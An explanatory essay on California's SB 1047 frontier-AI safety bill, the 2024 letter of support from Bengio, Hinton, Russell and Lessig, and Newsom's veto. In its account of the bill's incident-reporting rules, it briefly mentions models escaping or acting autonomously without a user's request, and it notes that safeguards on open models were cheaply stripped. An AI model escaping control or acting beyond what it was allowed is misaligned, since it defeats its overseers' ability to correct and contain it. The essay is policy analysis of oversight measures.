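# The Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig letter in support of California's SB 1047

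## What would SB 1047 have required, and how far had it got by August 2024?

In a letter on 7 August 2024, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and the leaders of both houses of the state legislature to enact SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. The legislature passed the bill at the end of that month, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

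Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. His target was catastrophe, as opposed to the everyday harms of AI such as deepfakes or biased hiring software. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), calls such a catastrophe a "critical harm" and defines four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
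- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. For example, a developer would not have breached the act if its chatbot repeated a chemistry textbook and someone used that information to cause harm.

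### Which models the bill covered

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. SB 1047 defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. Salaries and data did not count towards the cost.

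Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data, had its own lower thresholds. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its legal developer. This mattered most for open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights so that anyone can run or modify them, because it helped determine who would be responsible for a model that someone else had altered.

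Suppose computing costs 75 cents per 10^18 operations. A start-up spends $20 million on its own model. A large laboratory spends $150 million on another model, which buys 2 × 10^26 operations, and publishes the weights. Three other companies then fine-tune the laboratory's model on very different budgets.

| Model | Operations | Computing cost | Status under the final text | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
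| Start-up's own model | 2.7 × 10^25 | $20 million | Not covered | Nobody, under this bill |
| Laboratory's open-weight model | 2 × 10^26 | $150 million | Covered | The laboratory |
| Large fine-tune of it | 4 × 10^25 | $30 million | Covered, as a new model | The company that fine-tuned it |
| Medium fine-tune of it | 2 × 10^25 | $15 million | "Derivative" of the laboratory's model | The laboratory |
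| Small fine-tune of it | 4 × 10^24 | $3 million | Neither covered nor a derivative | Nobody directly |

The last row reflects an oddity in the drafting. The definition of a derivative covered unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and fine-tunes that cost more than $10 million but fell below the operations threshold. Read literally, it excluded cheaper fine-tunes, so a company that made one had no duties. The laboratory that trained the original model still had to explain, before training, how its tests would assess the risks of later modifications, which the bill expressly defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

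Whether the bill applied to fine-tuning also depended on the original model. A company that spent $30 million fine-tuning an open-weight model that had cost $40 million to train would have had no obligations under the bill, because the original was not a covered model.

At 75 cents per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations would cost only $75 million, so a model would need about 1.3 × 10^26 to reach the bill's $100 million threshold. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, was to reset the operations thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. As computing got cheaper, a model would have had to be larger to fall under the bill. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system met the definition.

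### What a developer had to do

Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol setting out its protections against critical harm, its testing procedure, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Senior staff had to take responsibility for carrying it out, and the developer had to publish a copy, with redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. The state attorney general could ask for the full version. The developer also had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers.

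Before releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer would also have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer would have had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer would have made that judgement itself, without needing an official's approval in advance, and could have been held accountable for it later.

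Under the final text, a court would have held that judgement to a standard of "reasonable care", the precaution that a sensible developer would take in the same position. The idea is an old one, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill cited the existing rule in California's Civil Code that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. SB 1047 did not impose strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product does however careful it was. A laboratory that tested properly, followed a sound protocol and still suffered a disaster would have had a defence. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have had to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how all this compared with the practice of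 other companies with similarly powerful models.

The shutdown requirement, which the press called a "kill switch", would have obliged a developer to be able to promptly halt the training of a covered model, the model itself, and every derivative under its control. This duty would not have extended to copies running on other people's machines after the developer had published the model's weights. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

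The bill would have required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had occurred. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, the failure of critical controls, unauthorised use to cause critical harm, and a model acting on its own other than at a user's request. An event counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so ordinary misbehaviour by a chatbot would not have qualified.

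From 1 January 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, give the auditor unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance that included an assessment of the harms the model might cause.

The whistleblower provisions were broader than the rest of the bill. A developer could not use contract terms to stop employees from going to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against them for doing so, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the model was too small to be covered by the rest of the bill, and even if the company had broken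 no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks counted as employees. The developer also had to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who had used it.

The attorney general could sue developers who violated the bill. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For the laboratory in the example, the maximum would be $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for later ones. These sums are small compared with the budget of a company that trains such models. Developers could also owe damages, including punitive damages. These had no fixed limit and were probably the larger threat. The attorney general could also ask a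 court to order a developer to comply before any harm had occurred.

The bill would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. It planned a public cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups, but only if the legislature later funded it.

### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) lists no committee votes against it until 2 July, when one member of the Assembly's Judiciary Committee voted no.

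Objections were louder outside the Capitol, and Wiener amended the text on 5 June, 20 June and 3 July. By the time of the letter, he had addressed part of the open-source developers' complaint. TIME reported that the version then before the Assembly exempted original developers from the shutdown requirement once a model had left their control, and treated a heavily modified model as a new one, for which whoever modified it would be responsible.

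Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig were defending that July text. On 7 August, the day they sent their letter, the Assembly Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its suspense file, where California's fiscal committees hold costly bills until they decide on many of them at once. On 15 August the committee passed the bill 11 to 3, on condition of substantial amendments, which were added to the text on 19 August.

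The most contested change concerned the legal standard. The July version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and critics had focused on that phrase. Wiener replaced it with "reasonable care". The difference is real, but smaller than the argument over it suggested. Developers may not be able to give assurance about a model whose abilities they do not fully understand. Under a duty of care, courts would
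 judge what the developer did, which they have long experience of doing.

The amendments also dropped a planned regulator. An early version of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, would have created a Frontier Model Division with the power to charge fees and a fund to hold them. The final bill instead had the existing Government Operations Agency write regulations, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Bustamante (2024) reports in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* that the amendments also removed the penalty of perjury. Developers would still have had to sign statements about their compliance, but without the threat of criminal prosecution for perjury.

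Two further changes narrowed the bill's reach. The $10 million floor for fine-tuning was added in August; before that, whether a fine-tuned model was covered depended only on the amount of computing used. The attorney general also lost the power to seek civil penalties for violations that had neither caused harm nor created an imminent threat. A laboratory would therefore no longer have faced a fine just for skipping its safety tests, as it could have under the July text, though the attorney general could still have asked a court to order the tests.

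The bill sent to Newsom kept the requirements for testing, a written protocol and a shutdown capability, as well as the whistleblower protection, but it was less strict than the version the letter endorsed.

The Assembly amended the text once more on 22 August and passed it on 28 August by 48 votes to 16. Because the Assembly had changed the bill, the Senate had to vote again, and it agreed on 29 August by 30 to 9. These tallies come from the official history, which FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) reproduces. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave slightly different figures in its press releases, with 49 to 15 for the Assembly vote in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29 to 9 for the Senate vote. California legislators can change or add their votes after the roll call, which probably explains the differences.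 Nine senators opposed the bill in August, after Wiener had weakened it, compared with one in May.

The bill went to Newsom on 9 September. He had until the end of the month to decide, and he vetoed it on the 29th. The legislature had until 30 November to override the veto but did not do so.

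## What did the letter argue, and how well do its claims hold up?

In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote on 7 August to Newsom, to Mike McGuire, the president pro tempore of the Senate, and to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly. They asked all three to support SB 1047. It was too early to ask Newsom to sign the bill, because the Assembly had not yet voted on it. They also warned that it would be "a historic mistake to strike out the basic measures". The warning was timely because the Assembly Appropriations Committee was about to decide how much of the text would reach the floor.

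### The four authors

Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who used to work at Google. Both had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Wiener's office called them the two most cited AI researchers of all time in a release on the California State Senate website. Russell, the only one of the four at a Californian university, teaches at Berkeley, directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI and wrote what TIME described as the standard textbook on AI. Lessig, a professor at Harvard Law School, founded Creative Commons, which supplies free licences for sharing copyrighted work. Open-source developers were among the bill's loudest critics, and Lessig's support may have influenced legislators who had heard that SB 1047 was an attack on open software.

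Three of the four had taken public positions on AI risk before. A California Legislature committee analysis had already noted in June that Russell had signed a 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and that Bengio and Hinton had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Expert opinion was also split. The bill's opponents included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, whom journalists often call a "godfather of AI" alongside Bengio and Hinton. Because a legislator who wanted to defer to experts had to choose which ones, the letter's arguments matter more than who signed it.

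### Catastrophe and "science fiction"

The four began with their fear that people would misuse AI to attack critical infrastructure or develop dangerous weapons. They expected the risk to grow as companies built autonomous agents, which take significant actions without human direction, and as AI overtook people in more fields. These fears closely match the bill's categories of critical harm.

The signatories admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but called them "probable and significant enough to make safety testing and common-sense precautions necessary". They based this judgement about when precautions are worth taking on their own expertise and gave no probabilities. They also said that some catastrophic risks "could emerge within years, rather than decades". Later events could support this forecast but hardly refute it, because it says only what could happen.

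Some AI investors had dismissed all this as science fiction. The four replied that if the risks are fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for them, and if they are real, it would be irresponsible to be unprepared. The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks. A company with a harmless model would never pay damages for a catastrophe, but it would still have to write the protocol, run the tests, hire the auditor and pay lawyers to assess what a court might later find unreasonable. These costs may well be modest for a company already spending more than $100 million on computing for one model. The argument depends on that, but the letter gives no figure for them.

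### Was it the "bare minimum"?

The letter's central claim about the bill was that it "outlines the bare minimum for effective regulation". The signatories supported this by noting that the bill set up no licensing system, did not make companies get an agency's permission before training or releasing a model, relied on companies to assess their own risks, and did not hold them strictly liable for a catastrophe. The June committee analysis had already called basic risk assessment "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" of the industry, and had also denied that the bill created a licensing regime. Bengio (2024) used the phrase "bare minimum" again in Fortune eight days after the letter.

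The statements about licensing and permission are correct. The one about self-assessment is correct but incomplete, because the bill also required outside audits. *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (Campus Technology, 2024) gave 2028 as the first year of these annual audits, but the final text moved the start up to 2026. Auditors would have checked whether a company was complying with the act, but the company would still have judged how dangerous its model was.

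Opponents disputed the letter's statement that the bill did not impose strict liability. In September the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) complained of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". By then the bill required reasonable care, so the complaint was wrong about most of it. The best support for the complaint is the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, because that clause does not itself mention how careful the developer had been. A court could in principle find an unreasonable risk that a careful developer had missed. But in deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, the court would probably have considered what a sensible developer would have done, and the four were right that this is not strict liability.

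Whether the bill was the minimum needed for effective regulation is a matter of opinion, and a list of what it left out cannot show that it was. The bill also required a shutdown capability and exposed developers to punitive damages. A legislature could have done less, for example by making companies publish their safety protocols without making them liable for unsafe releases. The four signatories would presumably have said that such a law would be ineffective, but they did not argue this.

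### Would it drive start-ups away?

Opponents said the bill would hamper innovation and push start-ups out of California. The letter's four signatories called this "false for multiple reasons" and gave five.

Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig wrote that the bill applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, which they called "out of reach for all but the largest startups". This is right for newly trained models.

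Fine-tuned models are the exception, because the July text set a computing threshold for them but no minimum cost, according to a summary the law firm Orrick (2024) wrote at the time. The table shows how much a company would have had to spend on computing to fall under each rule, at the earlier example's price of 75 cents per 10^18 operations. It includes the European Union's AI Act, which sets a threshold for the general-purpose models it treats as most risky.

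| Rule | Operations | Dollar condition | Lowest spending that triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, new model | More than 10^26 | Over $100 million | About $100 million |
| SB 1047 in July, fine-tune of a covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 | None | $22.5 million |
| SB 1047 final text, fine-tune of a covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 | Over $10 million | $22.5 million |
| EU AI Act, stricter tier | More than 10^25 | None | About $7.5 million |

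The four argued that start-ups could not afford to be covered, but a well-funded start-up can spend $22.5 million, even though somebody must already have spent $100 million on the original model. The $10 million floor that Wiener added in August makes no difference at this price of computing. It would have mattered if the price had fallen below about 33 cents per 10^18 operations, or if the state had lowered the fine-tuning threshold, as it could from 2027. Under the July text, which had no such floor, the state could have extended the rule to much smaller companies by lowering the threshold.

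Their second reply, that large developers had already promised to do much of what the bill required, is accurate. The June committee analysis found that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures the developers already claimed to follow. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* mentioned industry pledges to international leaders and at the White House. Wiener's office named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies with voluntary commitments to safety testing and protocols in a 2025 release on the California State Senate website.

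The four cited companies' safety commitments, which carried no penalty if broken, to show that the bill would cost little. A few lines later, they said that the public could not rely on those commitments because companies had "such massive incentives to do otherwise". Both claims can be true. The law would add little work for a company that keeps its promises. It would impose some cost on a company that would otherwise break them, and holding such companies to their promises is the reason to have the law. The argument about low cost therefore works best for the companies that least need regulating, though even they would have taken on a new legal risk.

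The third reply, that SB 1047 was "less restrictive than similar AI regulations in Europe and China", depends on what one counts. Europe's law was broader, but California's would have been stricter on a few points for the handful of companies it covered. The European threshold is a tenth of California's and has no dollar condition, so it covers many more models. The European act also regulates uses of AI that SB 1047 did not, such as in hiring. But NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), organised by a trade association for internet companies, asserted that some of the bill's mandates exceeded those of the EU AI Act. The shutdown requirement and the annual outside audit are plausible examples, since the European act does not directly impose either on makers of general-purpose models.

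China's 2023 rules control political content and require a security assessment for public chatbots that could sway opinion. The rules are more restrictive than SB 1047 but not very similar to it.

In their fourth reply, on relocation, the four said that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, and that large companies would not abandon the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid safety tests. The bill's definition of a developer had no condition about location, so it would still have covered a company that moved its head office to Texas but went on selling in California. The prediction that companies would stay is reasonable, but the four did not discuss the possibility that a company could stay and delay a model or withhold it from Californian customers.

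Finally, they predicted that safety checks would strengthen public confidence in AI, but gave no evidence for this. Polls showing majority support for the bill are not evidence either, because people can favour a safety law and still distrust AI afterwards.

### Sandwich shops and Boeing

The letter claimed that there were "fewer regulations" on potentially catastrophic AI systems "than on sandwich shops or hairdressers". Nobody seems to have counted the regulations, and it would be hard to do so. AI developers were already subject to general negligence law, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports to the federal government on the largest training runs. The line is rhetorical, but the contrast is real. A Californian hairdresser needs a state licence and a sandwich shop needs a health permit, whereas a company could train and release the most powerful AI model in the world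 without anyone's permission.

SB 1047 would not have required AI companies to get licences, as the four signatories emphasised, so a hairdresser would still have needed a permission that an AI company did not. Their comparison with aircraft and medicines has the same problem, because regulators approve both before companies may sell them. They also praised the bill for relying on companies' self-assessments, but then cited Boeing as proof that self-regulation ends horribly.

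This is not quite a contradiction, because SB 1047 would have added auditors, whistleblower protections and the threat of a lawsuit to the self-assessment. Still, the analogies support a stronger law than SB 1047. They fit the letter's closing description of the bill as a "first step" better than they fit its reassurance that the bill was "remarkably light-touch".

### Whistleblowers, and why a state should act

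The four strongly endorsed the whistleblower protections in particular, citing employees' accounts of "reckless" development at some leading companies. A group of current and former OpenAI employees had publicly raised concerns in June in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which said that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks.

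Companies attacked this part of the bill least. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that tech giants had said little about it, even in the long letters that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent to lawmakers. The June text protected only reports that a developer was out of compliance, and later amendments added protection for reporting an unreasonable risk.

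The four conceded that in "a perfect world" strong rules would be federal, but they argued against waiting because Congress was gridlocked and the Supreme Court had ended Chevron deference in June 2024. Under that doctrine, courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Without it, agencies would find it harder to extend old laws to cover AI. The four called the effect on agencies "disempowering", which is a little strong, because an agency can still act where Congress has clearly told it to. But Congress had given no such instruction on catastrophic AI risk. The bill also left room for a later federal law, since it would not have applied where federal law overrode it.

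### A forecast with a date

The four predicted that the mistake of removing the bill's basic measures would become "even more evident within a year", when companies released the next generation of systems. That sets a deadline of August 2025. It is easy to check whether more capable models had appeared by then, but much harder to check whether the mistake had become evident, because the four did not say whether that would take an actual attack or just a worrying laboratory test. They were writing about legislators stripping the bill and had not mentioned a veto, but the forecast applies to a veto too, since it removes every measure at once.

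The amendments mostly did not strip the bill as the four had feared. None of the main mid-August changes listed by Tech Policy Press removed a feature they had praised. The change to reasonable care even made their statement about strict liability easier to defend. But the amendments also reduced the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a disaster, which was a real loss for people who had just argued against trusting companies' promises.

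Two other supporters, former OpenAI employees Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), wrote on 23 August that they disagreed with some of the amendments Anthropic had requested. They still wanted the bill to pass, and accused OpenAI of fearmongering about it.

### What the press reported

The four gave the letter exclusively to TIME, and Pillay and Booth (2024) published the story the same day. Bengio told them by email that he did not expect companies to solve these risks alone while "locked in their race for market share and profit maximization". Lessig made a more political appeal, writing that Newsom could make California the national first mover and that there was "no better place" to start because so many of the top AI companies were in the state.

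TIME's article included the sandwich-shop line and the description of the bill as a bare minimum, and gave the opponents' case. It reported the claims about Europe, China and voluntary commitments without testing them. It quoted the warning of a "historic mistake" but ended the quotation before the sentence reached its forecast, so readers did not learn that the four had set themselves a deadline. It also left out their reply on science fiction, the Boeing comparison and the point about strict liability, which was the most relevant to the critics' arguments.

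Computing, a British trade publication, ran a short report, credited to TIME, that opened with the severe risks and the idea that the bill was a necessary first step. CalChamber (2024) publicised a letter against the bill from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose. Her letter was dated 7 August, the same day as the letter from the four.

### The appeals of September

After both houses passed the bill, its supporters appealed only to Newsom. *How to help pass crucial AI safety legislation*, a page on the campaign's website, asked readers to email him letters in their own words.

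In the first week of September, a group of academics including Lessig publicly backed the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, which names no other signer, reports that they called it a "solid step forward" but conceded that it did not address every risk. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, later counted over 70 academic researchers among its supporters, including Bengio and Hinton, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). That total covers the whole campaign and may not match the signatures on the academics' letter.

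On 9 September, current and former employees of leading AI companies published their own statement. Axios reported around 120 signatories, and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113. Hinton signed again, this time as a former Google researcher. Other signatories included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic; Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI; Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI; Saunders; and Kokotajlo.

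Their statement was more modest than the professors' letter, which had mostly argued that regulation was necessary. The signers named biological weapons and cyberattacks as risks that might come soon, and said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place. This was more useful than the letter in one respect, because insiders were better placed than the four professors to judge whether the companies could do what the bill asked. Tech.co, citing the San Francisco Standard, reported that 37 of the signers worked for companies that opposed the bill, including 19 at Google DeepMind.

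## Why did the experts' support not prevent the veto?

No published account shows how Newsom weighed the letter from Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig, or whether he read it. But he gave reasons for vetoing SB 1047, and the bill's supporters and opponents offered other explanations.

### Newsom's stated reasons

On 17 September 2024, while deciding whether to sign the bill, Newsom spoke at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024), he feared that the bill might discourage AI development, and he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He said California dominated the industry and he did not want to lose that position.

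Twelve days later, in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave mostly different reasons. He objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Regulating only the largest, he argued, could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to a large model even when the task was trivial. Finally, he wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He did not define the phrase, which presumably means evidence about how their abilities are developing.

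Newsom accepted two of the professors' premises. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that it might well have to act without Congress.

Newsom's point about small models has some merit. A model trained only on biological data can cost far less than $100 million and might still help someone design a pathogen. But that is a reason to extend the bill to small models, and the veto kept it from covering any models at all. Supporters also objected that nobody had fought the bill for sparing small models. The loudest complaint had been that it would hurt start-ups, and Newsom himself had just raised concerns about a chilling effect. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Scott Wiener summarised the governor's criticism as the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

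On a more charitable reading, Newsom did not contradict himself, because he wanted the rules to depend on what a system does and how risky that is. Many opponents held that view. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a letter that NetChoice also signed and published, said the bill's fundamental problem was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Under rules based on use, a small model that helps to run a power grid would be strictly regulated, while a large one that answers questions about parcel deliveries would not.

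Rules about use will not stop someone making a nerve agent, because they work only on people who obey them, such as hospital staff. If that person is using a model whose weights are public, regulators' best chance to intervene was before the developer released it. Newsom did not address this in his veto message, although mass-casualty weapons were the first harm listed in the bill.

### Experts on both sides

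The day before the four professors sent their letter, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", published an article against the bill. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that developers could not predict every use of their models and would become defensive if the law held them liable for misuse. She thought the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could switch off. She expected universities to suffer as well, since their students learn by studying open-weight models. She also called the cost threshold arbitrary and complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

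Bengio (2024) replied on 15 August in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office had helped to arrange, according to a note beneath it. Bengio pointed to the exception for models outside the developer's control, which was written with open-source developers in mind. He also disputed that openness is always good, citing an open model that people were using on a large scale to generate child pornography. Its developer had forbidden this use but could no longer withdraw the model. Bengio conceded that complying with SB 1047 would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise" for much more advanced open models.

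Bengio was right about the purpose of the exception, but the drafting partly excused Li's objection. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explains that the amendment of 20 June limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, including unmodified copies. But the same text also required a shutdown capability for "a covered model" without that limit. Read literally, this could include a model whose weights were already public. The August amendments added the missing limit, so the objection no longer applied when Newsom had to decide.

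The amended bill would still have burdened open-weight models. Brookings notes that people had stripped the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that a developer who published the weights of a dangerous model had not taken reasonable care. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley said that the amendments had reduced the harm to open-source developers but that compliance would still be a significant burden.

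Li's opposition gave politicians an expert to cite against Bengio and Hinton. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, then called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Fortune (2024) reported that they sided with Li. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory Google Brain, also campaigned against the bill. After the veto, he began his newsletter, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, with "We won!"

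The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) describes Newsom listening backstage at an AI conference while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign SB 1047. He recalled their positions as "absolutely" and "absolutely not", and said the outcome of a bill like this depends on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they are. This is the closest public evidence of how he treated expert advice, and it suggests he thought the experts' opposing views cancelled each other out.

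Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, suggested in KQED's *California Blinks* that officials who could not judge the technical dispute, and who heard many in the industry call the bill dangerous, may have seen a veto as the safer step. The four professors had treated uncertainty as a reason to require precautions. The two views differ over which mistake would be worse, and more signatures from scientists could not settle that question.

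Expert disagreement alone does not explain the veto. Legislators had access to Li's article and still passed the bill three weeks later. In his veto message, Newsom did not repeat her arguments about the shutdown requirement, open source or universities. He mainly shared her criticism of the threshold and her interest in other harms.

Newsom did trust Li's judgement, though. On the day of the veto, he announced that she would help lead a group developing new safeguards. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, found it "ironic" to give that job to outspoken opponents of the bill, and its supporters pointed out that Li had an AI start-up. Li replied that if she had a conflict of interest, so did the large technology companies that had long had the biggest say. Their exchange appears in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), Politico's account of the lobbying.

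### Donors, investors and access

Many supporters had a simpler explanation, that rich opponents of the bill had influence with the governor. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* makes this case most bluntly. It names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which hired Newsom's confidant Jason Kinney as a lobbyist. It also names Ron Conway, a Democratic donor with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, who reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) also blames an industry pressure campaign, and argues that AI companies mainly wanted to avoid liability for harm.

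There is good evidence that opponents had access to Newsom. Politico reported that they hired prominent lobbying firms, including some whose principals had ties to him. The Los Angeles Times counted more than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway, who had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. Salesforce head Marc Benioff, who interviewed Newsom on stage at Dreamforce, is godfather to Newsom's eldest child.

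None of this shows that money changed the decision. Conway had backed both Newsom and Wiener, who wrote the bill anyway. The newspaper's figure of nearly $800,000 for lobbying by Facebook and Google in the first half of 2024 covers dozens of policies besides SB 1047. Supporters also had famous and wealthy allies, including Elon Musk and many Hollywood actors. And Newsom defied the industry that same year by signing a law restricting addictive social media feeds for children, which two technology trade groups had opposed.

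Newsom may also have already agreed with the investors. He had long admired the industry, had written a book on bringing technology into government, and had resisted limits on self-driving trucks. The state's finances gave him another reason to oppose the bill, one that would have applied even if he had no technology donors. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition, especially from the industry that caused the sharpest swings in California's income tax revenue.

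### Pelosi, Wiener and the White House

Members of Congress rarely campaign against state bills. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren said she rarely wrote to the California legislature about its bills. Pelosi's intervention attracted the most suspicion. Wiener was interested in her seat in Congress and could have ended up running against her daughter Christine for it. Politico reported that many people saw Pelosi's statement as an attempt to undercut him.

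The Guardian also raised possible financial conflicts, noting that Lofgren's daughter worked as a lawyer for Google and that Pelosi's husband held $16 million to $80 million in stocks and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Pelosi's spokesperson responded that she owns no stocks and has no part in any transactions.

Even if the suspicion about Pelosi were correct, it would explain only her opposition. Newsom was close to her, but there is no public evidence that he vetoed the bill as a favour. Lofgren had set out her objections at length before Pelosi made her statement.

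A more direct theory is that Newsom vetoed the bill to protect his presidential ambitions. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for someone considering a presidential run within four to eight years. But Kamala Harris was then the Democratic nominee, and KQED observed that Newsom's hopes were presumably on hold. Ambition could also have been a reason to sign, because most voters appeared to like the bill and a candidate who had vetoed it would face heavy criticism if an AI disaster followed.

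### Was the bill flawed or premature?

Opponents said the bill failed on its merits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and said they duplicated federal work. The California Chamber of Commerce said that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and that requiring cloud providers to identify large customers was "industry-killing".

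The complaint about guarantees was wrong. Brookings points out that even the earlier standard of "reasonable assurance" explicitly did not mean full or practical certainty. It also rejects the claim, promoted by the start-up incubator Y Combinator, that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, and the amendments had removed the perjury penalty anyway.

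Lofgren and her House colleague Anna Eshoo made a more careful case for waiting in a letter to the speaker of the Assembly on 19 August (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They welcomed the amendments and supported the bill's whistleblower protections and public computing cluster, but still opposed the bill. Their main objection was that nobody yet had good tests or standards for AI safety, so a law requiring companies to test would have little basis. To prevent biological and chemical attacks, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools that an attacker needs. They also feared that the bill would push developers away from open models and entrench the largest companies.

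The objection that tests were immature was fair in 2024, but it applies more strongly to a fixed list of tests than to a duty of reasonable care, which could have become stricter as industry practice improved. The two members preferred federal action, but KQED reported that nothing of comparable scope had passed out of any congressional committee.

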